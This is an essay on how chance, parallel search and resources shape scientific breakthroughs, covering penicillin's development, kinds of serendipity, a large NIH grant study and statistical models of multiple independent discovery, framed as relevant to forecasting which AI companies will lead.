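# Luck, parallel search and resources in scientific breakthroughs, and what they imply for predicting who will lead in AI

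## Chance, planned search and being first

A scientific breakthrough is a result that opens a line of work that others then follow, rather than one that refines existing work. Usually many people are searching for it at once, some with far more money and equipment than others, and accidents affect who finds it and how soon. How much extra money helps has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend heavily to outdo one another, and where governments and investors want to know which of them will lead in a few years.

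Luck played a large part in the development of penicillin, but a smaller one than the usual story of pure luck suggests. About twelve years passed between the lucky event and the first good evidence of a usable drug, and it then took a wartime government to make the drug something pharmacies could stock.

### From a contaminated plate to a drug

In 1928 Alexander Fleming was a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London. By the usual account, which the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* follows, he returned from holiday on 3 September and began sorting dishes of staphylococci, the bacteria that cause boils and abscesses. A mould had landed on one dish, and the area around the mould was clear of bacteria. Fleming grew the mould by itself, found that its broth stopped many dangerous microbes, and named the active substance penicillin. In his Nobel lecture,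 *Penicillin* (1945), he said he had been working on something unrelated and added, "My only merit is that I did not neglect the observation."

Fleming was too modest. In 1922 he had described lysozyme, an antibacterial substance in tears and egg white, and had devised a simple test to study it. He filled a gutter in a culture dish with the material and streaked bacteria up to its edge. He later used the same test on penicillin. Few people who found a mouldy dish in 1928 would have had a suitable test ready.

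It is also unclear whether the accident happened as Fleming remembered it. *The Penicillin Myth* (Blake, 2025) explains that penicillin interferes with the walls that bacteria build as they grow, so it does almost nothing to colonies that have finished growing. Researchers who put it on mature colonies saw no change. Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, found by experiment that he could produce a result like Fleming's photograph if mould and bacteria reached the dish at about the same time, nobody put the dish in an incubator, and the room stayed below 20°C for four or five days. These conditions gave the mould a head start. Weather records for 1928 show a cold spell beginning on 28 July, just as Fleming went away.

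The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein prefers a duller explanation. Fleming's notebook has no entry on the mould until 30 October, and that entry records a planned test. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming was checking the mould for lysozyme, as he checked almost everything that came his way, and discovered that it attacked bacteria lysozyme could not touch. Blake sides with Root-Bernstein, mostly because Hare's version needs so many unlikely things to coincide. That is a fair reason, though no surviving document settles the matter. Either way this was serendipity, which means a valuable finding that the searcher was not looking for, or reached by an unforeseen route, and was able to recognise. (There are several kinds of it, and the two theories put Fleming in different ones.)

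Little progress followed the discovery. Fleming's assistants could not purify the substance, which broke down easily, and Harold Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry, also failed. In the subtitle of *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (1929), Fleming recommended penicillin for isolating a microbe then linked with influenza, which suggests he valued it as a laboratory tool. He also mentioned possible medical uses and, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, sent the mould to anyone who asked. Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, cured eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin in 1930, as Henry (2019) records in *Etymologia*, but nobody built on his work.

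Progress came from targeted search, meaning research aimed at a stated problem. In 1937 and 1938 Howard Florey, a pathologist at Oxford, and Ernst Chain, a biochemist in his department, decided to survey the antibacterial substances that microbes make. Edward Abraham, who joined them soon afterwards, recalls in *Launching the Antibiotic Era* that they chose three to study, including penicillin. Florey liked its effect on staphylococci, and Chain saw its instability as a challenge. Although the search was planned, neither expected it to produce a medicine, and Chain at first believed penicillin was a protein and so could never be used in the bloodstream.

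The war kept Norman Heatley from leaving for a post in Denmark, and Florey set him to work on penicillin. Heatley devised a much more convenient way to measure the amount in a sample, and a purification step that moved penicillin from a solvent back into water by changing the acidity. On 25 May 1940 the team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four. The untreated mice died within 17 hours. The treated mice lived for at least four days, and one was still well some weeks later.

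Scaling up penicillin from mice to people was very hard, and Heatley devotes a chapter of *Launching the Antibiotic Era* to the luck it needed. The mould yielded at most about a milligram of penicillin per litre, so the team grew it in pie dishes, tins and hospital bedpans. A glassmaker wanted six months to supply proper vessels. Florey happened to know a doctor in the Potteries who knew of a ceramics firm, and 174 vessels arrived two days before Christmas. In February 1941 an infected policeman, Albert Alexander, improved within days of his first injection but died after the supply ran out.

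That summer Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer raised the yield tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a waste product of corn milling. The laboratory was supposed to find a use for the liquor, so it tried it in nearly all its fermentations. A worldwide search for more productive moulds followed, with soil samples arriving from many countries, but the best strain came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. According to the American Chemical Society, the War Production Board then considered more than 175 companies and chose 21 to make the drug, and American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

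The organisers pursued parallel paths, meaning several approaches to the same problem at the same time. While some researchers learned to make penicillin by fermenting mould, chemists on both sides of the Atlantic tried to synthesise it. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, list this kind of redundancy among the things that crisis research should put ahead of the usual concern for efficiency. Abraham suspects that the promise of synthesis deterred some drug firms from fermentation altogether. About forty major organisations worked on synthesis, but by the end of the war they had made only a trace of penicillin, using a process designed for the wrong molecular structure.

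Asking whether a breakthrough came from luck or effort is usually a mistake, because both can contribute. In the case of penicillin, they alternated. A stray mould reached Fleming, who had a test ready for it. Later, a methodical survey happened to include the substance, which harms bacteria but not people. A laborious search for strains then ended with a melon from a local fruit stall, which was useful only to a laboratory that knew what to measure. Each attempt at a problem by one approach can be called a trial. Chance strongly affects whether any single trial succeeds. Resources (money, staff, equipment and, in AI, compute, the computing power available for research and for training and running models) largely determine how many trials a team can make and whether it can use a success. Fleming could not make full use of his discovery because he had no chemist who could preserve the substance.

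### Whether, when and by whom

People who argue about luck in science are often answering different questions, such as whether anyone will make a given discovery, when it will happen, or who will make it. In the case of penicillin, the role of luck is quite different for each question.

If the discovery is defined as an antibiotic that doctors can use inside the body, it is hard to believe that the world would have gone without one for long. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Florey (1945) traces reports of one microbe suppressing another back to the 1880s and says the literature was full of suggestions for using the effect against disease. He thought the missing piece was decent chemistry done alongside the biology. Once that was available, two groups started work at about the same time. René Dubos, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, announced an antibacterial substance from a soil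 bacterium in 1939, when Florey's group at Oxford had already begun its work. Streptomycin, which Selman Waksman's group found a few years later, is weaker evidence, because by then penicillin's success had prompted laboratories everywhere to look for antibiotics.

Heatley was less sure about penicillin. If Hare is right about the weather, a dish like Fleming's almost never forms, and Heatley wondered whether anyone had seen a second one in the sixty years since. This is a good objection to the claim that "the time was ripe", but it applies to only one way of finding penicillin. Blake points out that the effect is easy to produce if the mould grows first and the bacteria are added afterwards, and Florey describes a bacteriologist working in that order, with other organisms, in 1887. Anyone who surveyed moulds systematically in this way would eventually have found it. This can't be tested,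 and discoveries that several people made independently are better evidence on the general point than a single case.

But "eventually" could have meant 1935 or 1955, depending partly on resources and attention. Florey remembered the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi telling him in 1929 that existing methods could extract any natural substance, provided there was a quick test for it. If so, the drug could have come years sooner. Raistrick's failure is some evidence against that, but he lacked the quick test that Heatley supplied ten years later. Fleming credited the revival of interest to Dubos's results and to the sulphonamides, synthetic drugs that had persuaded doctors that chemicals could cure bacterial infections. Abraham's dates don't fit the claim about Dubos, since he has Florey and Chain choosing their survey before Dubos published. Money was tight at first. The immunologist Peter Medawar,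 a former student of Florey's, writes in the London Review of Books' *Howard Florey* that Britain's Medical Research Council gave less than the work deserved, and that the Rockefeller Foundation helped out with sums in the hundreds of pounds. Later, American money and factories clearly got the drug to ordinary patients sooner. It is much harder to say how much sooner the first cure would have come with more money in 1930, because hardly anyone then thought the problem worth spending on.

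Chance has the most room to affect who makes a breakthrough. Dubos and the Oxford group did the same kind of work in the same years, each with chemists and biologists collaborating closely. Dubos's substance turned out to be too toxic to use inside the body and penicillin did not, but neither group could have known this when it chose what to work on. Abraham thought Dubos had deserved better luck. Heatley quotes a later textbook suggesting that penicillin might have been rejected if the Oxford team had extended its safety tests from mice to guinea pigs. Smaller races within the project were also close. In August 1943 news reached Britain that chemists at the American firm Squibb had crystallised penicillin as a sodium salt. Abraham converted his own purest sample to the same salt, and it crystallised without further treatment.

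A discovery can be nearly certain even when who makes it is largely a matter of chance. If a dozen capable teams work on a problem that has a solution, any one of them may well fail this year, but they are unlikely to all keep failing unless they share the same mistake. With so many teams, each has only a modest chance of being first, and adding a thirteenth makes the discovery more likely and the winner harder to predict. A team that runs half of all the trials has a better chance than one that runs a twentieth, and in a field where one team runs nearly all of them, the winner is easy to predict. But confidence that a discovery will happen does not justify confidence about who will make it, and AI forecasters often treat the two as the same.

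### What counts as first

Here, "first" means first to demonstrate a working solution to the problem, soundly enough for other people to repeat and build on it. For penicillin, the problem was to cure infections inside the body, and the Oxford group did this first, in mice in 1940 and in patients in 1941. Paine's case is harder to judge because babies he treated with penicillin recovered ten years earlier. But they had eye infections, which were a smaller problem, and his work led to nothing further.

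Nobody in the penicillin story was first to the idea behind it. In the early twentieth century, researchers were already trying to make a treatment from a bacterial product called pyocyanase. By Florey's account, they had all the right ideas but inadequate biochemistry. Being first to the idea also differs from being first to a product. In March 1942 the first American patient received penicillin made by Merck, and two years later Pfizer opened the first commercial plant to grow the mould in deep tanks.

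American manufacturers stayed ahead in the quantity of penicillin produced, and most British companies switched to the American deep-tank method after the war. Medawar, following Florey's biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, adds that the British companies paid royalties on the method because Merck had applied for patents covering steps that the Oxford scientists had devised. Public credit went mainly to Fleming, who had stopped trying to purify penicillin years before anyone cured a mouse with it.

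## Unexpected discoveries: their kinds and how often they occur

Penicillin, the usual example of an accidental discovery, is a single case and a poor guide to how common such discoveries are. Researchers who have tried to count them report figures ranging from about one in six major discoveries to more than half of all papers, largely because they count different things.

### What counts as serendipity

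The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 1754. He took it from a Persian tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things they were not in quest of" (quoted in *The virtue of innovation*). The sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber found only 135 printed uses of the word in the next two hundred years, according to *Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014). Collectors and literary scholars used it before scientists did, according to *Pattern of accidental discoveries in science* (Heinze, 2005).

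Merton thought Walpole's definition of serendipity was too narrow for science because it rules out anyone who finds what they were looking for, even if they found it in a strange way. In Merton's version, from the 1940s, the observation must be unanticipated, anomalous (at odds with what people expected) and strategic, meaning that someone can use it to develop a new theory or extend an old one.

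Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples of serendipity. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts them into four types by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and which problem the discovery solved. Yaqub named the types after Walpole, Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

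| Type | Search | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different one | In 1897 Eduard Buchner was trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, and found that yeast extract with no whole cells in it still turns sugar into alcohol |
| Mertonian | Targeted | The one in hand, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
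| Bushian | Untargeted | One that already existed | In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg, who was studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and so discovered saccharin |
| Stephanian | Untargeted | One that came up later | In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask, and a dried film inside held the pieces together. He later heard about injuries from flying glass in car accidents and used the film to make safety glass |

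Real cases are often hard to classify under this scheme. Goodyear's accident with the stove looks like the result of an untargeted search unless his previous ten years of work are taken into account. Fahlberg's research had a broad remit, but a sugar importer paid for it. Yaqub's list also includes Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan, although it was the 606th compound in a long series of tests, and many people would call that persistence. Fleming's discovery is Walpolian if the mould was a stray, but closer to Merton's type if he was checking the mould for lysozyme.

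Yaqub also describes four mechanisms behind such discoveries. They overlap, and he thinks each is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone. One is theory, which gives people expectations that make an odd result stand out. The scientists who discovered nuclear fission had asked a clear question, whether irradiating uranium produces radium, so they could see that the result did not fit. Another is the observer. Many scientists had operated on African frogs whose skin contains a substance that kills microbes, but only Michael Zasloff noticed it. Yaqub includes instruments here because they change what a person can notice.

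Mistakes are the third mechanism. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness", and had a good example in experiments on how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light. Careful researchers had always kept the lighting the same. Kelner and Dulbecco left their plates at different distances from the window and found that daylight changes the result. The last mechanism is a network of people. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the faint radiation that fills the universe, but could make sense of it only after they contacted other physicists.

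Yaqub checked whether particular types go with particular mechanisms and found no significant link (p = 0.28). That result isn't reliable, because he took the stories as he found them, and Merton himself suspected that many were exaggerated or legends. The scheme is useful for sorting discoveries, but it can't show how common any type is, because people collect stories that are surprising.

### Bush, Kilgore and the case for counting

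How often discoveries happen by accident became a political question in 1945. Vannevar Bush argued, in the report that shaped American science policy after the war, that nobody can neatly plan science or tie it to social goals. On medicine he wrote that useful discoveries "have often come from remote and unexpected sources". Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted the government to aim research at particular social and economic goals and to give politicians as well as scientists a say in where the money went.

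The National Institutes of Health (NIH), now the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has mostly taken Bush's side. The first head of its grants programme wrote in 1946 that side paths in research often lead to more important findings than the main ones. During the debates over the War on Cancer, NIH spokesmen objected to targeting cancer alone, arguing that cancer research benefits from work on other diseases. In 1997 the director, Harold Varmus, gave a similar answer to critics who wanted spending to match the harm that each disease does. Patient groups that lobby for money for their own disease assume the opposite, as do members of Congress who set up new institutes for particular diseases.

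Bush's argument for untargeted research depends on surprises being more common, or more valuable, when nobody has set a target. Two of Yaqub's four types come from targeted search, so a long list of happy accidents doesn't by itself support untargeted research.

But Yaqub thinks the size of unexpected discoveries may matter more than their frequency. He traces a chain of perhaps eight lucky finds, beginning with a Peruvian tree bark that relieved fever. William Perkin was trying to make its active ingredient, quinine, when he stumbled on a coal-tar dye. Ehrlich found that dyes stick to bacteria, which gave him the idea of chemicals that kill microbes selectively. The chain continues through the sulphonamides to penicillin. A few accidents like these could matter more than thousands of small ones, in which case a count of all accidents would be a poor measure of their importance.

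A company may pay for research and get a result that it has no use for but another organisation can profit from. Economists already argued that companies invest too little in basic research because rivals can copy the results. Yaqub points out that unexpected results make this problem worse, because a rival may be the only one able to use them. But a company can also keep the benefit, as Pfizer did when trials of Viagra, which it was developing for angina, showed a different effect.

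For decades both sides argued from anecdotes. When Yaqub won a European grant to study the question, he told the ERC's *Looking for one thing* (2017) that there was little strong evidence to guide policy beyond some famous examples.

### Where 91,000 medical grants led

The largest count so far came from that line of work. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) linked 90,962 NIH grants from 2008 to 2016, worth $94.1 billion, to the 715,961 papers that came out of them. Some papers credit several grants, so there were about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

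The NIH assigns each grant to categories such as a disease or a field of research but does not categorise papers, so Aslan and colleagues built a program to label them. They trained 11 algorithms on 90% of the grant abstracts, using the NIH's own labels, and tested them on the remaining 10%. The best one gave more weight to words that are rare in other abstracts, and learned a dividing line for each category between the abstracts that belong and those that do not. It scored 74% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. The researchers counted a category as unexpected if the program assigned it to a paper but the NIH had not assigned it to the paper's grant. For example, diabetes would be unexpected in a paper on cancer and diabetes funded by a grant for cancer alone.

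On this measure, 70% of papers had at least one unexpected category. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the team merged similar ones into 32 groups, and the figure fell to 58%. To account for the program's mistakes, they also randomly removed unexpected labels at the rate the program was known to assign each one wrongly. After this, 66% of papers still had an unexpected category, or 55% with merged groups.

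As a further check, two experts read the abstracts of 40 disease grants and one paper from each, in scrambled order, and classified them by the standard international list of diseases. Of the 38 usable pairs, the program had found something unexpected in 19, and the experts agreed with it on 18 of those. They also agreed with it on 15 of the 19 pairs in which it had found nothing unexpected. This is reassuring, although 38 pairs is a small check on a million, and all of them came from disease grants.

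Bush and Kilgore could each have cited these results in support of their views. Most papers went beyond the grant's categories, but only 13% fell entirely outside them. The typical paper covered some of what the grant was for and some other work too.

The comparison between kinds of grant gives Bush's view less support. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a narrowly defined area and invites applications. Such grants rose from 2% of the total in 1985 to over 25% by 2015. They were about 4 percentage points more likely than other grants to produce a paper with an unexpected category, after the team adjusted for things like the grant's size and its initial number of categories. The main type of grant for projects that scientists propose themselves was about 6 points less likely than the rest to do so.

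Other signs of applied research gave mixed results. Grants about a disease were no less likely to produce at least one unexpected category, but unexpected categories made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Clinical grants were a little more likely to produce at least one, but unexpected categories again made up a slightly smaller share. All these differences are small compared with the overall 70%, and the study can't show what caused them. Aslan and colleagues raise the possibility that some NIH managers use invitations to support unusual science that ordinary reviewers would turn down.

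These results don't measure breakthroughs. A paper may count as unexpected because it adds a minor fact about a second disease, even if it leads nowhere. When the team repeated the analysis on the most cited papers, down to the top 1%, the results changed by at most 1.4%. Citations are a rough guide to importance, but if accidents were the main source of important work, the most cited papers would probably stray further than the rest, and they hardly did.

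The measure also misses Merton's type of serendipity completely. If Goodyear had held a grant to study rubber, his paper on rubber would have counted as fully expected, even though his discovery involved an accident with a hot stove. Scientists may also have had a category in mind all along even if it is missing from their grant, as Aslan and colleagues acknowledge. The 70% figure is best read as a measure of how far research spreads across topics. It does not show that 70% of medical research is accidental.

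### New tools and who gets them first

For *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics examined more than 750 major discoveries, rather than papers, and found that about one in six involved a reported serendipitous moment. A review, *Scientific Creativity*, cites analyses in which about a quarter of discoveries relied significantly on chance. These figures are fairly close, given how loosely people use the word "serendipity", but both depend on judgements that can be wrong. For example, the review treats penicillin as a pure accident on the grounds that nobody then knew moulds could harm bacteria, but *The virtue of innovation* points out that Joseph Lister and John Burdon Sanderson had both seen this happen more than fifty years earlier.

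Krauss's main claim is that these accidents happen because someone has used a powerful new tool for the first time. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube (a glass tube with an electric current running through thin gas) revealed X-rays, and an advanced spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. The discoverers weren't looking for these things, but anyone with the tool was likely to come across them. In his book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Krauss puts the average gap between a new tool and the discovery it made possible at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half and 6 since then. He concludes that funders could speed up discovery by paying people to build tools.

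*The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, 2009) credits the great discoveries of radio astronomy to the right people being in the right place at the right time with powerful new instruments, many of which they had built themselves. The field began when Karl Jansky, looking for the source of interference on telephone links, detected radio waves from space. Theorists predicted pulsars about thirty years before anyone found one, but the discovery had to wait for suitable instruments. Kellermann also says that the designers of big telescopes never predicted what their telescopes would become known for. So an astronomer with a new kind of telescope can reasonably expect to find something surprising, but can't predict what it will be.

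The claim is less well supported as a general law. Krauss's list, described in *Redefining the scientific method*, consists of 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes and 228 more from textbooks that rank the greatest scientists. It leaves out new instruments that revealed little, so it can't show how likely a new tool is to lead to a breakthrough.

Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026) also defines a new tool broadly. It counts a discovery as relying on one if the method or instrument was recent and the researchers were applying it to that problem for the first time. Much ordinary research would meet this definition. Krauss reports that every one of the major discoveries did, and if so, new tools cannot explain why one in six came as a surprise and the rest did not. A sample of ordinary papers from the same years would be a useful comparison.

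In the blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), Torgal asks whether, if the claim is broadly right anyway, whoever controls the money and the machines will decide what science discovers. The answer depends on how many people have the tool.

In an article for History.com, Greenspan quotes a specialist who says that almost every physics laboratory already had the equipment to produce X-rays, because experiments with cathode rays were so popular. Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating and varying other people's experiments in 1895 when he noticed a mysterious glow. His rival Philipp Lenard complained that Röntgen would have been unknown without Lenard's own work on cathode rays. Lenard had a point, since any of dozens of physicists might have seen the glow first. Because the equipment was so common, the discovery was very likely within a few years, but nobody had a good reason to predict that Röntgen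 would make it.

Few people have a new tool at first, so it would help to know who they are likely to be. Krauss's *Discovery tools* covers the ten methods and instruments that led to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the laser and PCR, a way of copying DNA. Krauss estimates that each inventor spent less than $10,000 in 2025 prices on the first version. Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator cost about $467. Only three of the ten tools came from a university ranked in the top 50, and half of the inventors were not yet professors. Most of the inventors had run into the limits of an existing tool and set out to overcome them.

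Money was evidently a poor predictor of who would invent these tools. But Krauss chose the ten tools because they later succeeded, the newest dates from 1985, and the first version of a tool usually costs much less than later ones. Lawrence's later accelerators cost about a hundred times as much as his prototype.

New equipment also needs people who can make something of it. Röntgen's rivals had the same kind of tubes he did, but he discovered X-rays. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, an earlier paper with the same title as Kellermann's, discusses plans for a giant radio telescope, the Square Kilometre Array. It warns that access to new technology does not guarantee great discoveries, and that human factors matter just as much.

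Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials, is the opposite case to X-rays. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, at Leiden in the Netherlands, mainly wanted to liquefy gases. According to Physics World's *Taming serendipity*, he turned his laboratory to the behaviour of cold metals only after he had liquefied helium in 1908. His team tested mercury because it is easy to purify, and were astonished when its resistance suddenly vanished at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The choice of mercury was lucky, because many metals would not have shown the effect. But if Leiden had picked the wrong metal, it would have had time to try another, since no other laboratory could yet get metals that cold.

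## The same discovery made independently by several people

Dozens of physicists had the equipment to notice X-rays in 1895, but only one laboratory could have found superconductivity when Leiden did. Those are judgements about what people could have done, and discoveries that several people made independently are firmer evidence. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and one made by a single person or team a singleton. For example, Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time.

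### Merton's hypothesis

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They broadly concluded that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people are working on a problem, somebody is almost bound to solve it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Robert Merton pointed out that many people, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had reached this idea independently over the previous century or so. Hardly anyone had done more with it than add examples.

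Merton and Elinor Barber chose 264 multiples for close study. Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) sorts them by the number of discoverers: 179 had two, 51 had three, 17 had four, six had five, eight had six, one had seven and two had nine. Of the 36 cases from before 1700, 92% led to a serious dispute over who was first, but only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century did. Merton suspected that scientists were getting used to the idea that somebody else was probably working on the same thing.

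In the 1961 paper, Merton also proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, singletons needed special explanation, whereas most people assumed that singletons were normal and that multiples needed explaining.

His main argument was that a scientist who is halfway through a problem and sees the answer in a journal will usually drop it, so the history books record one discoverer where there would have been two. On this view, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises it, singletons are multiples that somebody forestalled, and the evidence is how much scientists worry about priority. People who expected no rivals would have no reason to rush into print. Henry Cavendish's work provides a check on the argument, because many of his findings remained unknown after he died and so could not deter anyone.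 Other people made those discoveries again.

Some evidence suggests that researchers are often beaten to a discovery. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, described by the economist Matt Clancy in *How common is independent discovery?*, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Patents provide a cleaner test. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but in 2000 it began publishing most of them after 18 months. Later applications that overlapped with a pending one then fell by 5–15%. Evidently some inventors stop when they learn that they are too late, but this can't account for most of the overlap.

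This evidence doesn't show that all discoveries would be made by more than one person. Anyone can claim that a discovery made only once would have been made again if the first hadn't become known, and it is hard to think of a finding that would prove them wrong. Merton was more careful than his slogan suggests. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many people tried and failed. If only one or two people are working on a problem, its solution may be far from inevitable, at least for a while.

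He also answered those who credit progress to genius. He thought great scientists make discoveries that other people would have made eventually, but that one great scientist makes as many of them as a large group of lesser ones. In terms of trials, a genius has more successes over a working life than other people do, and may well have them sooner.

### Multiples as the result of chance

The historian of science Derek Price proposed a simpler explanation for Merton's numbers. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined a thousand blindfolded men each grabbing an apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples. Some apples end up with one man's hand on them, some with several and many with none, so there are plenty of multiples even though no apple is riper than any other.

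The arithmetic is short. Suppose that N people are searching and that each has a small chance p of making a particular discovery, whatever the others do. The average number of discoverers is then N × p, which can be called μ. If N is large and p is small, the chance that exactly k people make the discovery is very close to

μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. For the apples, μ is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1, which gives a 37% chance that nobody finds a given apple, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. For a thousand possible discoveries, that means 264 multiples. Merton's collection happens to be the same size, so the two can be compared directly.

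| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries, if μ = 1 | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | outside the collection |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The match is good for two to four discoverers. The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the idea more formally in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). He estimated the mean from the shape of each of several lists, including a new one of his own, and compared the predicted and actual numbers of discoveries made by two people, three people and so on. He also got means of about 1 and good fits, and concluded that chance explains the pattern better than the ripeness of the times does.

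But people who think discoveries are inevitable can cite the same 264 cases. They argue that in each doublet, one discoverer could have died in childhood and science would have lost nothing. People who emphasize luck reply that if μ is 1, there are also 368 possible discoveries that nobody made for every 264 multiples.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. In Price's model, luck determines whether a particular man gets a particular apple, but the chance that anybody gets it depends on the number of men. With three thousand men instead of one thousand, μ, the average number of men per apple, rises from 1 to 3. The share of apples that nobody reaches for falls from 37% to 5%, and two or more men reach for 80% of all the apples. More time has the same effect as more people if the search continues at the same rate.

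We can't determine the true value of μ in a given field from the lists, because they contain only multiples. The top two rows of the table therefore come from the formula, not from observation. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process. In some, news of a success reached the other searchers, or some discoveries were easier than others. All six produced the same mix of doublets and triplets but different numbers of unmade discoveries, so the 37% is not a very reliable extrapolation.

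The bigger problem is at the bottom of the table, where a mean of 1 predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers and Merton had eleven. Each pair of neighbouring rows also gives an estimate of μ, and these estimates should all be the same. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets should be μ/3, quadruplets divided by triplets should be μ/4, and so on. Merton's counts give a μ of about 0.9 from the first pair, 1.3 from the second and 1.8 from the third. The most likely reason is that possible discoveries are not like identical apples, because some attract far more people than others.

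Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a similar result with more data. They compared how well Poisson curves and power laws, which allow for many more extreme cases, fit four datasets: Merton's collection, 1,434 multiples that Simonton gathered, 880 from a databank of protein structures, and 624 breakthroughs from the past 120 years that they found using a language model and a very large citation database. The power law fit better, and they concluded that multiple discoveries are not independent events. This counts against the simplest version of the chance model. It also gives little support to the idea that all discoveries are equally inevitable, because a long tail means that a few problems attract many researchers.

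### When two discoveries are really one, or really different

All these counts depend on being able to tell when two people have made the same discovery. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas's list (he counts 148 entries) for being vague on this point. With a loose enough definition, nearly anything is a multiple. Edison, Swan and Lodygin, for example, all have a claim to the light bulb, but each made a different lamp. A historian who defines the invention as "electric light from a glowing filament" counts three inventors, while one who defines it as a lamp that people could buy and use at home may well count only one.

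It is also difficult to know whether two discoverers were independent. One of Merton's footnotes contains an example. In 1884 Sigmund Freud was investigating cocaine and guessed that it might numb the eye. He wound up the work to visit his fiancée and suggested the idea to a friend, the eye specialist Leopold Königstein. When Freud got back, he found that another friend, Carl Koller, had done the decisive experiment. Königstein then claimed to be a co-discoverer. Freud had talked to both men about cocaine, so what looks on paper like a simultaneous discovery may not have been an independent one.

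People can also forget where they got an idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a 1956 textbook that numbered its tables by the page they appeared on, and soon learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis thought he had come up with the idea himself, but he also thought that the handbook was probably in his office, among books his predecessor had left him, and that he might once have looked at it. It was easy for him to be honest about something so trivial, but Merton found the same doubt in Freud and in the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton.

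If two people who made the same discovery both got the idea from a third person, their success is weak evidence that the discovery would have happened without that person. It is still good evidence that the race between the two was close.

The biggest weakness of the lists is how people compiled them. Historians and sociologists wrote down the cases they had heard of, and they were much more likely to hear about a quarrel between two great scientists than a minor result that nobody duplicated. Clancy points out that such lists prove multiples are possible but don't show how common they are.

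### Measuring how often it happens

To find out how often scientists independently make the same discovery, researchers need a record of everything in a field, including the dull parts. Structural biology comes close to having one. Scientists normally have to deposit a protein's three-dimensional shape in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence, before they publish it. Hill and Stein used these deposits to identify cases where two teams were working on the same protein before either had published. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened with 2.9% of proteins, according to Clancy's review of this and several similar studies.

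Hagstrom's survey gives nearly the same rate for 1966. Of the scientists he asked, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If people were on average halfway through, that comes to about 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year, and found 197 out of 3,488, or 5.6%. Clancy thinks that is too high because some of those papers had the same author. The rate for American patents is far lower. Until 2013 the patent office held a formal contest whenever two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided only 1,329 of these from 1998 to 2014, while inventors filed millions of successful applications.

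These rates are much lower than Merton's account implies. If 2.9% of solved proteins had a second solver, Price's formula gives a μ of about 0.06, whereas the famous cases suggested 1. Part of the gap must come from forestalling, because Hill and Stein could only see rivals who had deposited a structure. Most of it probably arises because famous discoveries are unusual.

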